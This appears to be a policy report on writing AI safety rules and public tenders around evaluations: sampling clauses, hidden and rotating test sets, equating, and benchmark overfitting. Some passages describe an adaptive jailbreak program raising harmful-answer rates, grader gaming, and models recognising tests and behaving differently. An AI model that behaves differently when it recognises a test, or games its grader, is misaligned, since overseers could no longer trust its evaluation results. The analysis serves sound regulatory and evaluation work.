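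Later guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and links to its January 2026 draft. A law that cited AI 800-2 by number today would therefore risk entrenching a draft.

The Network's advice starts from the same point as the ministry's clause. Before looking for a benchmark, evaluators should state why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and list what they leave out. They should then record whether each candidate benchmark measures the property directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome they care about. A provider could attach that record to its evidence, so an inspector could see at once if a general-knowledge test was being used in place of a safety test.

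The guidance also warns that automated grading can distort the choice of property, because evaluators may drift towards whatever a machine can score. For instance, software can easily detect the words "I can't help with that", but those words don't show whether the rest of the answer was safe.

Evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings should also do so on one set of items and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. At those proportions, the ministry would need roughly 500 to 745 prompts in total to have 149 for the final evaluation. According to the guidance, the number of items matters more than the percentage, so a provider with many items need not keep to this split.

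The Network recommends that evaluators keep full records of answers and grading, along with the exact model version, hosting company and settings. Its glossary lists documenting and approving experiments before testing begins as best practice. That would expose the repeated attempts that make a lucky pass likely. The guidance excludes refusal tests, so a drafter who uses these rules in the ministry's clause is extending them to a new use.

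### What widely used benchmarks leave uncovered

A drafter might save effort by accepting results from the benchmarks that developers already report. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well such benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

The researchers reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that these companies used, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contained 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers compared three language models' labels with the experts' labels. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

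Averaged across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count in more than one category. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

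Prandi and colleagues then grouped these categories under the Code's four main risks:

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation is misleading because it consists mostly of questions about hallucination and social bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The total may also count questions with several labels more than once. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions came from the category "misalignment with human intent", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which doesn't show whether a model will follow its instructions.

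The study's choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. It included no dedicated test of cyber or biological capabilities, even though its survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's tests. xAI's December framework named four such tests. The zeros therefore describe only these six benchmarks, not everything developers do. The result still gives drafters a strong reason to define the harm first. Under a rule that accepted "widely used benchmarks", an agency could receive nearly 200,000 answers and learn almost nothing about loss of control.

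Prandi and colleagues suggest either one comprehensive benchmark based on the Code or a set of specialised ones. An official comprehensive test would be convenient, but it would bring back the problem of a single named target. Specialised tests would be easier to replace one at a time. Prandi and colleagues also want regulators to consider other evidence, including red-teaming and monitoring during use.

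### Whether a safety test measures more than capability

Even a test of the right subject may mainly reward general capability, a problem that a 2024 study discussed by Prandi and colleagues calls "safetywashing". Models and tests have changed since then, but Bench-2-CoP shows how easily capability can be confused with safety. It counted 88,648 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU as tests of hallucination, because a model that gets a fact wrong has said something false. A more knowledgeable model would score better on those questions without being any more careful to admit when it doesn't know an answer.

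The framework *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) calls the missing quality discriminant validity, which means that a test can separate properties that ought to be distinct. The ministry could ask for direct evidence of it, such as results from running the test on both the finished product and a version of the same model without safety training or filters. Both versions have roughly the same knowledge, so a large difference in the rate of unsafe answers suggests that the test detects the effect of the safety measures. If the rates are similar, either the test is measuring something else or the safety measures do very little.

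### Vagueness, cost and self-chosen tests

The Brussels and Berlin think tank interface describes the drafter's dilemma: overly specific rules become obsolete, and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. A clause that said only "the product shall be safe" would deserve that criticism. With the six decisions made, the ministry's rule could be quite precise:

1. The provider shall show, with 95% confidence, that the product gives unsafe answers to fewer than 2% of requests for dangerous help, as Annex A defines them.
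2. The product shall refuse no more than 5% of the harmless requests that Annex A describes.
3. An independent body shall draw the test prompts at random from the population in Annex B. The developer shall not see them before the test.
4. The provider shall register its sample size and grading method in advance, and report every run.
5. The provider shall give the authority all answers, marks and settings, with a check of the grader against human marks.
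6. The authority may reject evidence, with written reasons, if it finds a fault in the sampling, the grading or the match with real use. It may run its own test, and its result prevails.

The annexes are still somewhat vague, and people will argue about what makes a request dangerous. A named benchmark has the same problem, but its designers have already settled the argument in their scoring instructions, perhaps without telling anyone. Annexes A and B can also become targets. If the authority never revised the prompt population, developers would learn its style, and the clause would gradually have the same effect as naming a test.

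Small firms can fairly object to the cost. Grading enough answers for the statistics adds little to it. If a human needs three minutes per answer, 523 answers take about 26 hours. Writing realistic prompts, hiring independent evaluators and preparing the records cost far more. The Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms, and those that struggle to arrange outside evaluations can ask the AI Office for help. A national authority could also supply the prompts and a checked grader, which would make results easier to compare. It would have to keep the prompts private, because publishing them would create a new benchmark.

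A third worry is that providers who choose their own tests will choose easy ones, which is a real risk wherever the authority can't judge the evidence. New Zealand's building code of the early 1990s required results, such as keeping water out, and let builders decide how to achieve them. Many houses leaked and rotted. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the failure, put much of the blame on weak accountability for the results. The ministry's clause limits the provider's ability to choose an easy test, because an independent body selects the prompts and the authority can repeat the test. The provider can still choose how to make the product safe.

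Coglianese and Crum's doubt about performance tests for general models also applies here. The clause works because the ministry picked one product and one kind of harm. The ministry has no population to sample for harms that nobody has yet described, so it would still need a management-based duty to look for new risks and deal with them.

### The claim that no test result can support regulation

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) rejects the whole approach, contrasting AI tests with crash tests. Engineers understand the forces in a collision, so they can expect a car that survives a crash at 100 kilometres an hour to survive one at a lower speed. Nobody understands the causes of a language model's behaviour well enough to make that kind of inference, so a model may pass every test and then fail on a slightly different request.

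Their experiment supports part of this argument. They took 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on government rules and company policies, and gave each one 20 wordings and layouts, changing details such as punctuation, capital letters and the opening sentence but not the request itself. They ran the prompts on 11 open models and had another model, GPT-4o mini, grade the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wordings. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap reached 20 points.

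With 160 requests, a difference of 5 points is only eight answers, and the highest and lowest of 20 results will differ somewhat by chance. For a typical model, about a quarter of the comparisons between wordings showed statistically significant differences. The models were fairly small by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different for the strongest ones. Even so, a 20-point range makes a pass mark on a single wording nearly meaningless.

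But the experiment also suggests a remedy. If wording affects the result, the prompt population should include the different ways people write, and the sample should draw from all of them. Estimating the failure rate from a random sample doesn't require a theory of why the model fails, just as a pollster doesn't need a theory of how each voter decides. The conclusion holds for the population the ministry defined, at the time of the test, and Stanovsky and colleagues are right that it gives no guarantee beyond that.

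That limit matters most when users deliberately look for a weakness, because their requests aren't a random sample. If a product gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 33% chance of getting at least one. A person who has found a reliable trick will succeed much more often. The ministry should therefore require red-teaming in addition to the sample, and continue to check real conversations after release.

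As an alternative to benchmarks, Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers of regulation by application. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human expert in the process and audits of real outputs. Lower-risk uses, such as summarisation tools, would need only warnings and disclaimers. The audits would catch failures that no one foresaw before release. However, an audit also needs a sample, a definition of an error and a limit on how many errors are acceptable, so the auditor would face most of the same six decisions. Stanovsky and colleagues do not say which tier a general chatbot belongs to, although any member of the public using one could encounter the kinds of failures seen in the experiment.

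The objection is strongest for harms where even one failure would be a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe answers is below 1 in 10,000, a provider would need about 30,000 independent prompts with no unsafe answers and almost no grading errors. Even that rate might be too high for help with a biological weapon. A sampling clause suits frequent harms of limited severity. For rare catastrophic harms, the authority has to rely on expert attacks, safeguards that don't depend on the model's answers, and the power to stop a release.

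## Keeping test content fresh: hidden, rotating and varied tests

Under the ministry's clause, an independent body must each year find several hundred prompts that developers have not seen, and keep the new results comparable with the old ones. Four existing schemes deal with some version of this problem. They differ in who writes the test items, who sees them beforehand and who runs the test.

### A practice set and a hidden official set

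MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark gives developers one set of prompts to practise on and keeps another for the official test. Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts for version 1.0 (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, defamation and self-harm. It also holds prompts in reserve so it can replace some of the official ones.

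Because the practice and official prompts come from one pool, a system should score about the same on both sets. A developer can look for weaknesses on the practice prompts without using up the official ones. If the developer trains the system on the practice prompts, however, its practice score may no longer predict its official grade, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

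The grader is also secret. It is a group of language models that jointly rate each answer, and a developer with a copy could build it into the product as a filter. The product would then block every answer the grader would mark unsafe and earn a perfect grade without being perfectly safe. Practice runs may weaken this protection. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists an online practice test that uses the private grader, and developers can see how practice tests classify individual prompts. With enough runs, a developer could learn to predict the grader's ratings without seeing an official prompt.

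MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a result to give the version number and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. A law that cited version 1.0 as a dated reference could therefore require a result that MLCommons tells buyers to ignore.

### A blind test run by a government

NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on each. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. AILuminate's official test instead needs a model that MLCommons can reach online, so MLCommons has to send the prompts to whoever hosts the model.

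NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far: 641 items on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on variants in the human genome and 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. None is a safety benchmark. The third measures whether a model notices a public-safety event, not whether the model itself behaves safely.

The programme is also very new. According to its road map, NIST (2026) started with results from a single model and plans to expand in four phases, aiming eventually for hundreds of tasks. It will publish scores with measures of uncertainty, and it protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new ones.

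A ministry could copy the division of labour, in which specialists write the test items and a neutral public body runs them. Voluntary participation would work less well for a legal requirement, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay away, and one with a very valuable model may refuse to hand over a copy. The ministry would need the power to compel testing, and probably a secure way to test models that stay on the developer's own machines.

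### Question banks that each provider writes

In China, providers write their own tests within limits that the authorities set. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists 31 risks. Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, with a minimum number for each risk, and should update the question bank at least monthly. The list includes threats to China's political system as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a drafter elsewhere would borrow only the structure.

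For the assessment, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The provider samples 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95%. In another sample of 300 ordinary questions, it may refuse no more than 5%. This limit closes a gap that AILuminate leaves open, since MLCommons acknowledges that a system could pass its benchmark without giving any useful answers.

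The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that builds on the 2024 document, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 90% minimum, and the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions reports that it also keeps the 1,000-question sample and the refusal test.

The weakness is that the provider knows every question. The 2025 standard suggests using a continuously updated question bank to optimise the model and then testing it again. If the assessment draws on the same bank, a score of 95% may show only that the provider trained the model on the test questions. Scores are also hard to compare, because one provider's 2,000 questions may be much easier than another's. The advantage is that hundreds of different banks give developers no single shared target. Chinese officials can also put their own questions to a model during registration, as the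 *Financial Times* reported in 2024, and a provider cannot prepare for those so easily.

### Scenarios with values that the tester chooses

Vehicle regulators can vary a test without hiding much of it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. It describes types of test, such as another car cutting in ahead, but leaves the speeds and distances to the technical service, the body that tests vehicles for the approval authority. The technical service must record the values it picks so that others can repeat the test.

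This works because the regulation sets the pass standard as a formula. When a slower car cuts in at a steady speed and has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is longer than:

time in seconds = (difference in speed ÷ 12) + 0.35

If the cars' speeds differ by 10 metres per second, the system must avoid the crash whenever impact is more than about 1.2 seconds away. At a difference of 20 metres per second, the limit is about 2 seconds. A manufacturer can read all of this in advance, but it cannot tune the car to one speed and one distance, because the tester may choose any values in the system's operating range. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach and add checks on how the manufacturer manages safety. Few vehicles have gone through either procedure, so there is little evidence yet on how well variation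 prevents tuning.

The ministry could treat a prompt in the same way. In the request for tablets to put in a father's tea, the tester could vary the victim, the excuse, the language and where in the conversation the request comes. Five victims, six excuses, eight languages and four positions give 960 versions of one scenario, but these are reworded prompts and should not be counted as 960 independent ones. Ghosh and colleagues list padding a benchmark with reworded prompts among the ways it can mislead.

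A tester could also adapt the prompts to each model. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval tried to get harmful answers using a program that revised its prompts after each attempt. The success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that beat one system often worked less well on another. Adaptive testing therefore finds weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts misses, but providers no longer face the same test, so it is better suited to red-teaming than to setting a pass mark.

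| Scheme | Who writes the items | Who knows them beforehand | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Suppliers hired by MLCommons | Developers know the practice set only | MLCommons |
| AITE | Outside data providers | The data provider and NIST | NIST |
| Chinese question banks | Each provider | The provider | The provider, which reports the result |
| Automated driving | Regulators define the scenarios and the tester sets the values | Manufacturers know the scenarios but not the values | A technical service or the authority |

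For the ministry, combining a hidden set like AILuminate's with varied scenarios like those in vehicle approval looks most promising. Varying the scenarios makes a leak less damaging, because someone who has seen one version still doesn't know the next. But the ministry still needs a grader, because no formula can determine whether an answer about sleeping tablets is unsafe.

### Keeping the pass standard steady when the items change

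New items are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language. This is sensible for advertising, but an authority that tests models every year has to decide whether this year's 86% is better or worse than last year's 90%.

Exam boards solve this with equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty between editions of a test. Suppose each edition of benchmark X contains 200 shared prompts, which do not count towards the score, and 300 prompts of its own. Last year's models took the old edition and this year's models took the new one:

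| Prompts | Last year's models | This year's models |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shared prompts | 85% | 85% |
| 300 prompts unique to the edition | 88% | 82% |

The two groups did equally well on the shared prompts, so they appear equally safe. The 6-point difference on the other prompts must then come mostly from the prompts themselves. The new edition is about 6 points harder, so the pass mark should move from 90% to 84%. If the shared prompts counted towards the score, the difference would shrink to 3.6 points and the pass mark would be 86.4%.

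The shared prompts are the weak point of this method, because developers have had two years to encounter them. Suppose some have leaked, and this year's models score 90% on them instead of 85%. The authority would conclude that this year's models are 5 points better and that the new edition is about 11 points harder. It would lower the pass mark to 79%, so the leak would make the test easier for everyone to pass. The authority should therefore check each shared prompt separately, drop any whose results shift sharply relative to the rest, and replace some of the shared prompts every year.

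AI testers also have an option that exam boards lack, because a downloaded model with fixed weights, unlike a person, is unchanged by taking a test. The authority can keep a dozen such models and run them on both editions in the same week. If they average 88% on the old prompts and 82% on the new ones, the difference comes from the prompts, so the two editions need not share any items. Models that predate both sets of prompts cannot have trained on either, but they may fail differently from the newest models, so the authority should replace some of them from time to time.

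AILuminate bases its grades on a comparison of this kind. MLCommons takes the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their results as the reference. A system earns "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If harder prompts raise both rates, the ratio between them changes less than the raw score.

But the standard also tightens whenever small open models improve. If the reference rate is 2%, a system with 2.5% unsafe answers is "Good". If next year's reference falls to 1%, the same system drops to "Fair" even though it is no less safe. Ghosh and colleagues intend the grades to become more demanding. A moving standard may suit a buyer who wants to keep up with the market, but if a statute required a particular grade, the legal duty would change each time somebody released a better open model.

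Equating can also hide a real change. If users discover a new trick for getting dangerous advice and the new prompts include it, scores will fall because the models are less safe in use. Lowering the pass mark to compensate would remove the information the ministry wanted. The authority should correct for accidental differences in difficulty, such as clumsy wording, but not for new threats. The ministry's sampling clause mostly avoids the problem, because its 2% limit applies to a defined population of requests and every random sample estimates the same rate.

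### How a hidden set wears out

Secrecy alone does not keep a test reliable, because every score gives the developer some information about the items. Suppose the official set has 1,000 items and a model's true pass rate is 90%. Its score will usually fall within about 2 points of 90%. If the developer submits 100 versions that differ only by chance and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 92.4% on average. The chosen version is no better than the others and would score about 90% on new items.

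| Submissions | Average gain with 1,000 items | Average gain with 12,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |

A difference of a couple of percentage points can decide whether a model passes. A model whose true score is 88% has about a 3% chance of reaching a 90% pass mark in one attempt, but a more than 90% chance of reaching it at least once in 100 attempts.

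These figures assume that each version's mistakes are independent. Versions of one model usually fail many of the same items, which makes the gain from luck smaller. But a developer can also keep each change that raised the score, discard the rest and build the next version on the result, so that the model gradually fits the hidden items.

The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. With three attempts, the 88% model has about an 8% chance of passing. The limit has to cover the whole company and all close variants of a model, or the developer will submit the same product under several names. MLCommons does not let developers run the official test on demand.

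Coarser feedback also keeps a test useful for longer. MLCommons gives developers a report of grades but doesn't list the prompts their system failed. If the reference rate is 2%, a system that improves from 2.9% unsafe answers to 1.1% stays at "Good", so a developer that makes small changes learns little from each attempt. The developer can still see where to concentrate, because the report includes 12 hazard grades as well as the overall one. A provider that has lost its place on the market will want much more detail than these grades give.

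Retiring used items removes the advantage developers gain from learning about them. The authority can replace a fixed share each year and publish the old ones, which then serve as practice material. MLCommons says it will replace prompts over time and note the changes in each release. New prompts also help reveal overfitting, since a model tuned to the old prompts will tend to do worse on the new ones.

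None of this helps if the developer records the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare AI tests with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. A student remembers a few questions, but a company that hosts a model receives the full text of every prompt and can store it. An official AILuminate run sends out all 12,000 prompts, so a provider that logs them could have the whole test after one run.

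MLCommons asks providers not to record its prompts. Appendix 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers external evaluation, goes further and bars signatories from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. The ministry could write a similar ban into its clause, but breaches would be hard to detect because logging happens on the provider's own servers.

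The authority can also limit how much each run exposes. If it draws 1,000 prompts at random from a bank of 12,000, one run reveals about 8% of the bank. Ten separate draws reveal about 58%, so the bank lasts much longer but still needs new prompts. MLCommons cannot do this under its current method because its grades depend on running the full set. A closed environment like NIST's gives stronger protection, provided the model cannot send anything out.

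### Secrecy and the right to a fair test

A provider that fails a secret test may reasonably ask how it can defend itself. American banks have taken a similar complaint to court. Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has tested every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It changes the scenario each year, for example by assuming a different fall in house prices, and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. Since 2020, the result has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold.

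The Fed publishes each scenario, but for years it disclosed its models only in part. It feared that if it disclosed them fully, banks would shift their money into assets whose risks the models underestimated and pass the test without being safer. Banks objected that an undisclosed calculation was costing them billions and that their capital requirements jumped from year to year without a proper explanation.

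In December 2024 several trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They argued that it had broken administrative law by setting binding requirements through models and scenarios that the public had no chance to comment on. The day before, the Fed had announced that it would make the test more open.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full and invite comments on them, and to do the same with each year's scenarios before using them. Governor Michael Barr voted against the plan and warned that it would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed adopted that year's scenarios after inviting comments, but left the banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models.

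The dispute suggests that a regulator that hides too much may later have to disclose more than it would like. The comparison is limited because a bank cannot pass by memorising the scenario and still holds real loans when the test begins, whereas a model that has seen the prompts may pass without changing in any other way. The case for hiding live test items is therefore stronger in AI, but the case for hiding the rules is not.

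Truong and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. They would keep the questions and answer keys private but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works roughly this way. Its questions stay confidential, while the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

They would also hide the scoring thresholds, which goes too far for a legal requirement. A provider cannot plan to meet a limit it does not know, and a court might refuse to enforce one. The economic models they review support some secrecy, but the conclusions depend on whether firms are assumed to respond by gaming the test or by improving the product. One model supports a compromise in which the regulator announces two possible sets of weights and then chooses between them at random, so that a cautious firm spreads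 its effort over everything that might count. The ministry could announce that it will test four hazards in depth each year, chosen by lot from a public list of 12, with the same pass standard for each.

For the ministry, a workable division would be to publish:

- the property and the marking instructions, with worked examples
- the population of requests and the method of drawing a sample from it
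- the sample size, the pass standard and the measured error rate of the grader
- the prompts it has retired, with the models' answers and marks.

The body running the test would keep secret the live and reserve prompts, the values drawn for each varied scenario, and the exact models that do the grading. To prove that it did not alter the test after seeing the results, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the live set before testing begins. Once it retires and releases the prompts, anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

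A provider that fails also needs a real chance to appeal. The ministry could let an independent reviewer, bound by confidentiality, read the disputed prompts and mark the answers again. It could also show the provider a sample of the prompts it failed and then retire them. Each appeal would use up some prompts, so the body that runs the test needs enough in reserve to replace them.

### What new items cannot repair

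If the ministry chose the wrong property to measure, changing the prompts will not fix that. AILuminate's first version uses only single prompts, so it cannot cover a user who gradually persuades a chatbot to give unsafe answers over an hour, however often the prompts change. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular system would get far more unsafe answers than their prompts do.

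Rotating the prompts also does not fix a flaw in the grader. If the grader misses dangerous doses when they appear in a story, a model that hides doses in stories will pass this year's prompts and next year's. Ghosh and colleagues found that grader error was the largest source of uncertainty they observed in AILuminate. They designed the grader to miss few unsafe answers, so it wrongly marks many safe ones as unsafe. Equating does not reveal such errors, because the same grader marks both editions. The clause's check against human marks can reveal them if it uses a fresh sample of answers whenever the models or the prompts change.

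The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 developers and independent researchers reported that leading models could often tell test prompts from ordinary use, and that some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, a model behaved somewhat worse after researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, noted that such recognition had become more common. The evidence comes mostly from artificial situations, and recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Still, a regulator can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in a test will do so outside it.

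A model can recognise a test by its style without having seen any of its items, so keeping the items secret does not prevent this. Prompts from hired writers may be unusually tidy, get to the dangerous point too quickly or lack the false starts of a real conversation. New prompts from the same writers will have the same signs. Ghosh and colleagues compared the length of AILuminate's prompts with that of real chatbot conversations, but the prompts are still invented, partly because privacy makes real requests hard to obtain.

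The ministry can at least measure how easily models recognise its tests. It could mix test prompts with anonymised real conversations and ask several strong models to pick out the tests. If they do little better than guessing, the prompts are probably realistic enough, but if they are right 80% of the time, the prompts need rewriting before anyone relies on the score. A model might hide its ability to spot a test, which is another reason to check real conversations after release. If 1% of a product's answers are unsafe in the test but 4% are unsafe in public use, its provider has not met the limit, whatever the reason for the difference.

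## Buying AI by evaluation: writing the tender

A public buyer has an advantage over a ministry writing a general rule because it knows what it wants the product to do. Suppose a town council wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit. It can take real questions from its help desk and see which bidder's product answers them best. A named benchmark, such as benchmark Y, a public test of general knowledge, can still enter the tender at any of six steps, usually because it saves somebody work.

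| Step | Wording that relies on benchmark Y | Wording to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the task | "A leading model, as shown by benchmark Y" | "Answers residents' questions about housing benefit in the languages the help desk uses" |
| Set minimum requirements | "At least 80% on benchmark Y" | "At least 80% correct answers to questions drawn from the council's records" |
| Choose award criteria | "Two points for each percentage point above 80% on benchmark Y" | "20 points for 80% up to 90% correct, 40 points for 90% or more" |
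| Test bidders | "Bidders shall submit their scores on benchmark Y" | "The council shall put the same unseen questions to every product" |
| Accept delivery | "The supplier shall confirm its score on benchmark Y" | "The council shall test the installed product on new questions before it pays" |
| Re-test after updates | "New versions shall score no lower on benchmark Y" | "The council may test a new version before residents use it, and keep the old one if the new one fails" |

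### Describing the task

The council should start by identifying what residents ask, how a wrong answer could harm them and which questions the assistant must pass to a person. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she does not qualify for support, she may lose months of it, whereas a long-winded answer wastes only a minute of her time. Without this step, the council cannot tell whether benchmark Y is relevant.

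NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) introduces a method for this work. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. An organisation following the method uses "events" and "tools" to produce data on "blocks", which are tied to whatever it wants to measure. For the council, an event could be an afternoon in which twenty benefits officers try to get the assistant to make mistakes, and one block could cover whether the assistant admits when it doesn't know a rule.

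Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the method's four stages:

1. Articulate and organise: the council states its objectives.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the tests.
3. Apply and measure: it runs them.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for its decision.

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, and it includes a warning about Goodhart's law. Marks, a risk consultant, expects organisations to turn the method into a checklist anyway. When reading any vendor's report, he would ask what the vendor wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it left untested. A council officer can ask those questions without being a data scientist. But because the method is so flexible, the council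 still has to make the hard choices, such as where to set the pass mark.

### Minimum requirements and the Intel precedent

European public buyers have already replaced a brand name with a benchmark once, and the benchmark then caused a dispute of its own.

In the early 2000s many authorities asked for computers with Intel processors, or with a minimum clock speed. In 2004 the European Commission opened proceedings over such tenders, starting with Germany and Italy and then adding France, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden. It objected to naming Intel because other firms, chiefly AMD, made chips that could do the same work. Some buyers had written "Intel or equivalent", but the Commission did not accept this where they could have described the performance they needed. Clock speed was a poor substitute because chips of different designs do different amounts of work per clock cycle. The Commission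 advised buyers to use performance benchmarks instead.

One benchmark that buyers used was SYSmark, which measures how quickly a computer completes tasks in common office programs. A minimum SYSmark score can favor one chip without naming it, because the score depends on which programs the test includes, how much each one counts, and how their developers compiled them, or converted their source code into instructions for the processor. Intel makes a compiler, the software that does this conversion. Intel and AMD both belonged to BAPCo, the industry consortium that produces SYSmark.

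In December 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Intel, alleging among other things that Intel had designed its compiler to make software run more slowly on competitors' chips, and that benchmarks using such software could mislead buyers. Intel settled in August 2010 without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed to tell software developers about the compiler's limits on other firms' chips, and to set aside $10 million for developers who wanted to switch compilers. Afterwards, Intel's performance claims carried a notice that test software, such as SYSmark, might be optimised only for Intel's processors.

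AMD left BAPCo in June 2011 over the next edition, SYSmark 2012. It argued that the test did not represent ordinary office use and ignored graphics processing, a strength of AMD's new chips. It also pointed out that governments relied on the score in tenders. BAPCo replied that AMD had voted for more than 80% of the edition's development milestones and that the consortium had supported every proposal AMD made.

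AMD had an obvious commercial interest, and because of the settlement no court ruled on the compiler allegations, so the case doesn't prove that SYSmark was biased. But a buyer who required a minimum score was relying, probably unknowingly, on design choices that one bidder had helped to make and another disputed. An AI buyer can make the same mistake when a language model grades the answers. If that model comes from the same developer as one bidder's product, it may give higher scores to answers in that product's style.

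### What "or equivalent" would mean for a benchmark

Article 42 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, gives the council two ways to write a specification. It can describe the performance or function it needs, precisely enough for bidders to understand, or it can cite a standard or similar technical reference and add the words "or equivalent". It can also combine the two. The article restricts references to a particular make, source or process that would favour or exclude certain firms. The council may use such a reference only if the subject of the contract justifies it, or if it cannot otherwise describe what it needs precisely enough, in which case it must add "or equivalent".

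In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands over a tender for a weather station that required the UNIX operating system without adding "or equivalent". In January 2025 it applied Article 42 to a Belgian network operator that had asked for sewer pipes of stoneware and concrete, which excluded a maker of plastic pipes. The court held that a buyer that names a material must add "or equivalent" unless the subject of the contract makes that material unavoidable.

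An AI benchmark doesn't fit these categories well. A test that a university team put online is rarely a formal standard, and it isn't a make of product. A cautious council would still add the words "or equivalent", and would then have to decide what they mean. A buyer that cites a standard may not reject a bidder that proves by any appropriate means that its product meets the requirement in an equivalent way.

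Suppose the tender requires "80% on benchmark Y or equivalent", and a bidder offers 80% on benchmark Z. The two scores aren't equivalent if Z is easier. To find the equivalent score, the bidder could run several other models on both tests. If models that score about 80% on Y score about 71% on Z, then 71% on Z is equivalent, provided that both tests measure the same property. Another bidder might ignore both tests and show that its assistant answers housing-benefit questions correctly. This is better evidence than either benchmark score because the council wants an assistant that can answer those questions, and the tender could have asked for this evidence directly.

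If the council has a reason to cite Y, it should state in the tender which alternatives it will accept: "A bidder may rely on another test that measures the same property on comparable questions. The bidder shall show, with results from at least five models on both tests, which score on that test corresponds to 80% on Y." Otherwise, the council will have to make up a rule after it has seen which bidders need one.

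### Award criteria and a three-point lead

Two bidders pass the minimum. On 400 questions from the help desk, bidder A gets 344 right (86%) and bidder B gets 332 right (83%). A charges €110,000 and B charges €100,000.

The council gives up to 60 points for price and 40 for accuracy. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and any other bid gets 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Accuracy points rise in a straight line from 0 at 80% to 40 at 100%, so each percentage point is worth two points. A wins by half a point, so the council pays €10,000 more for 12 extra correct answers.

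A's 12-answer lead may be luck. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, and two equally accurate products would differ by 3 points or more about one time in four. The 95% range for the true difference runs from 2 points in B's favour to 8 in A's.

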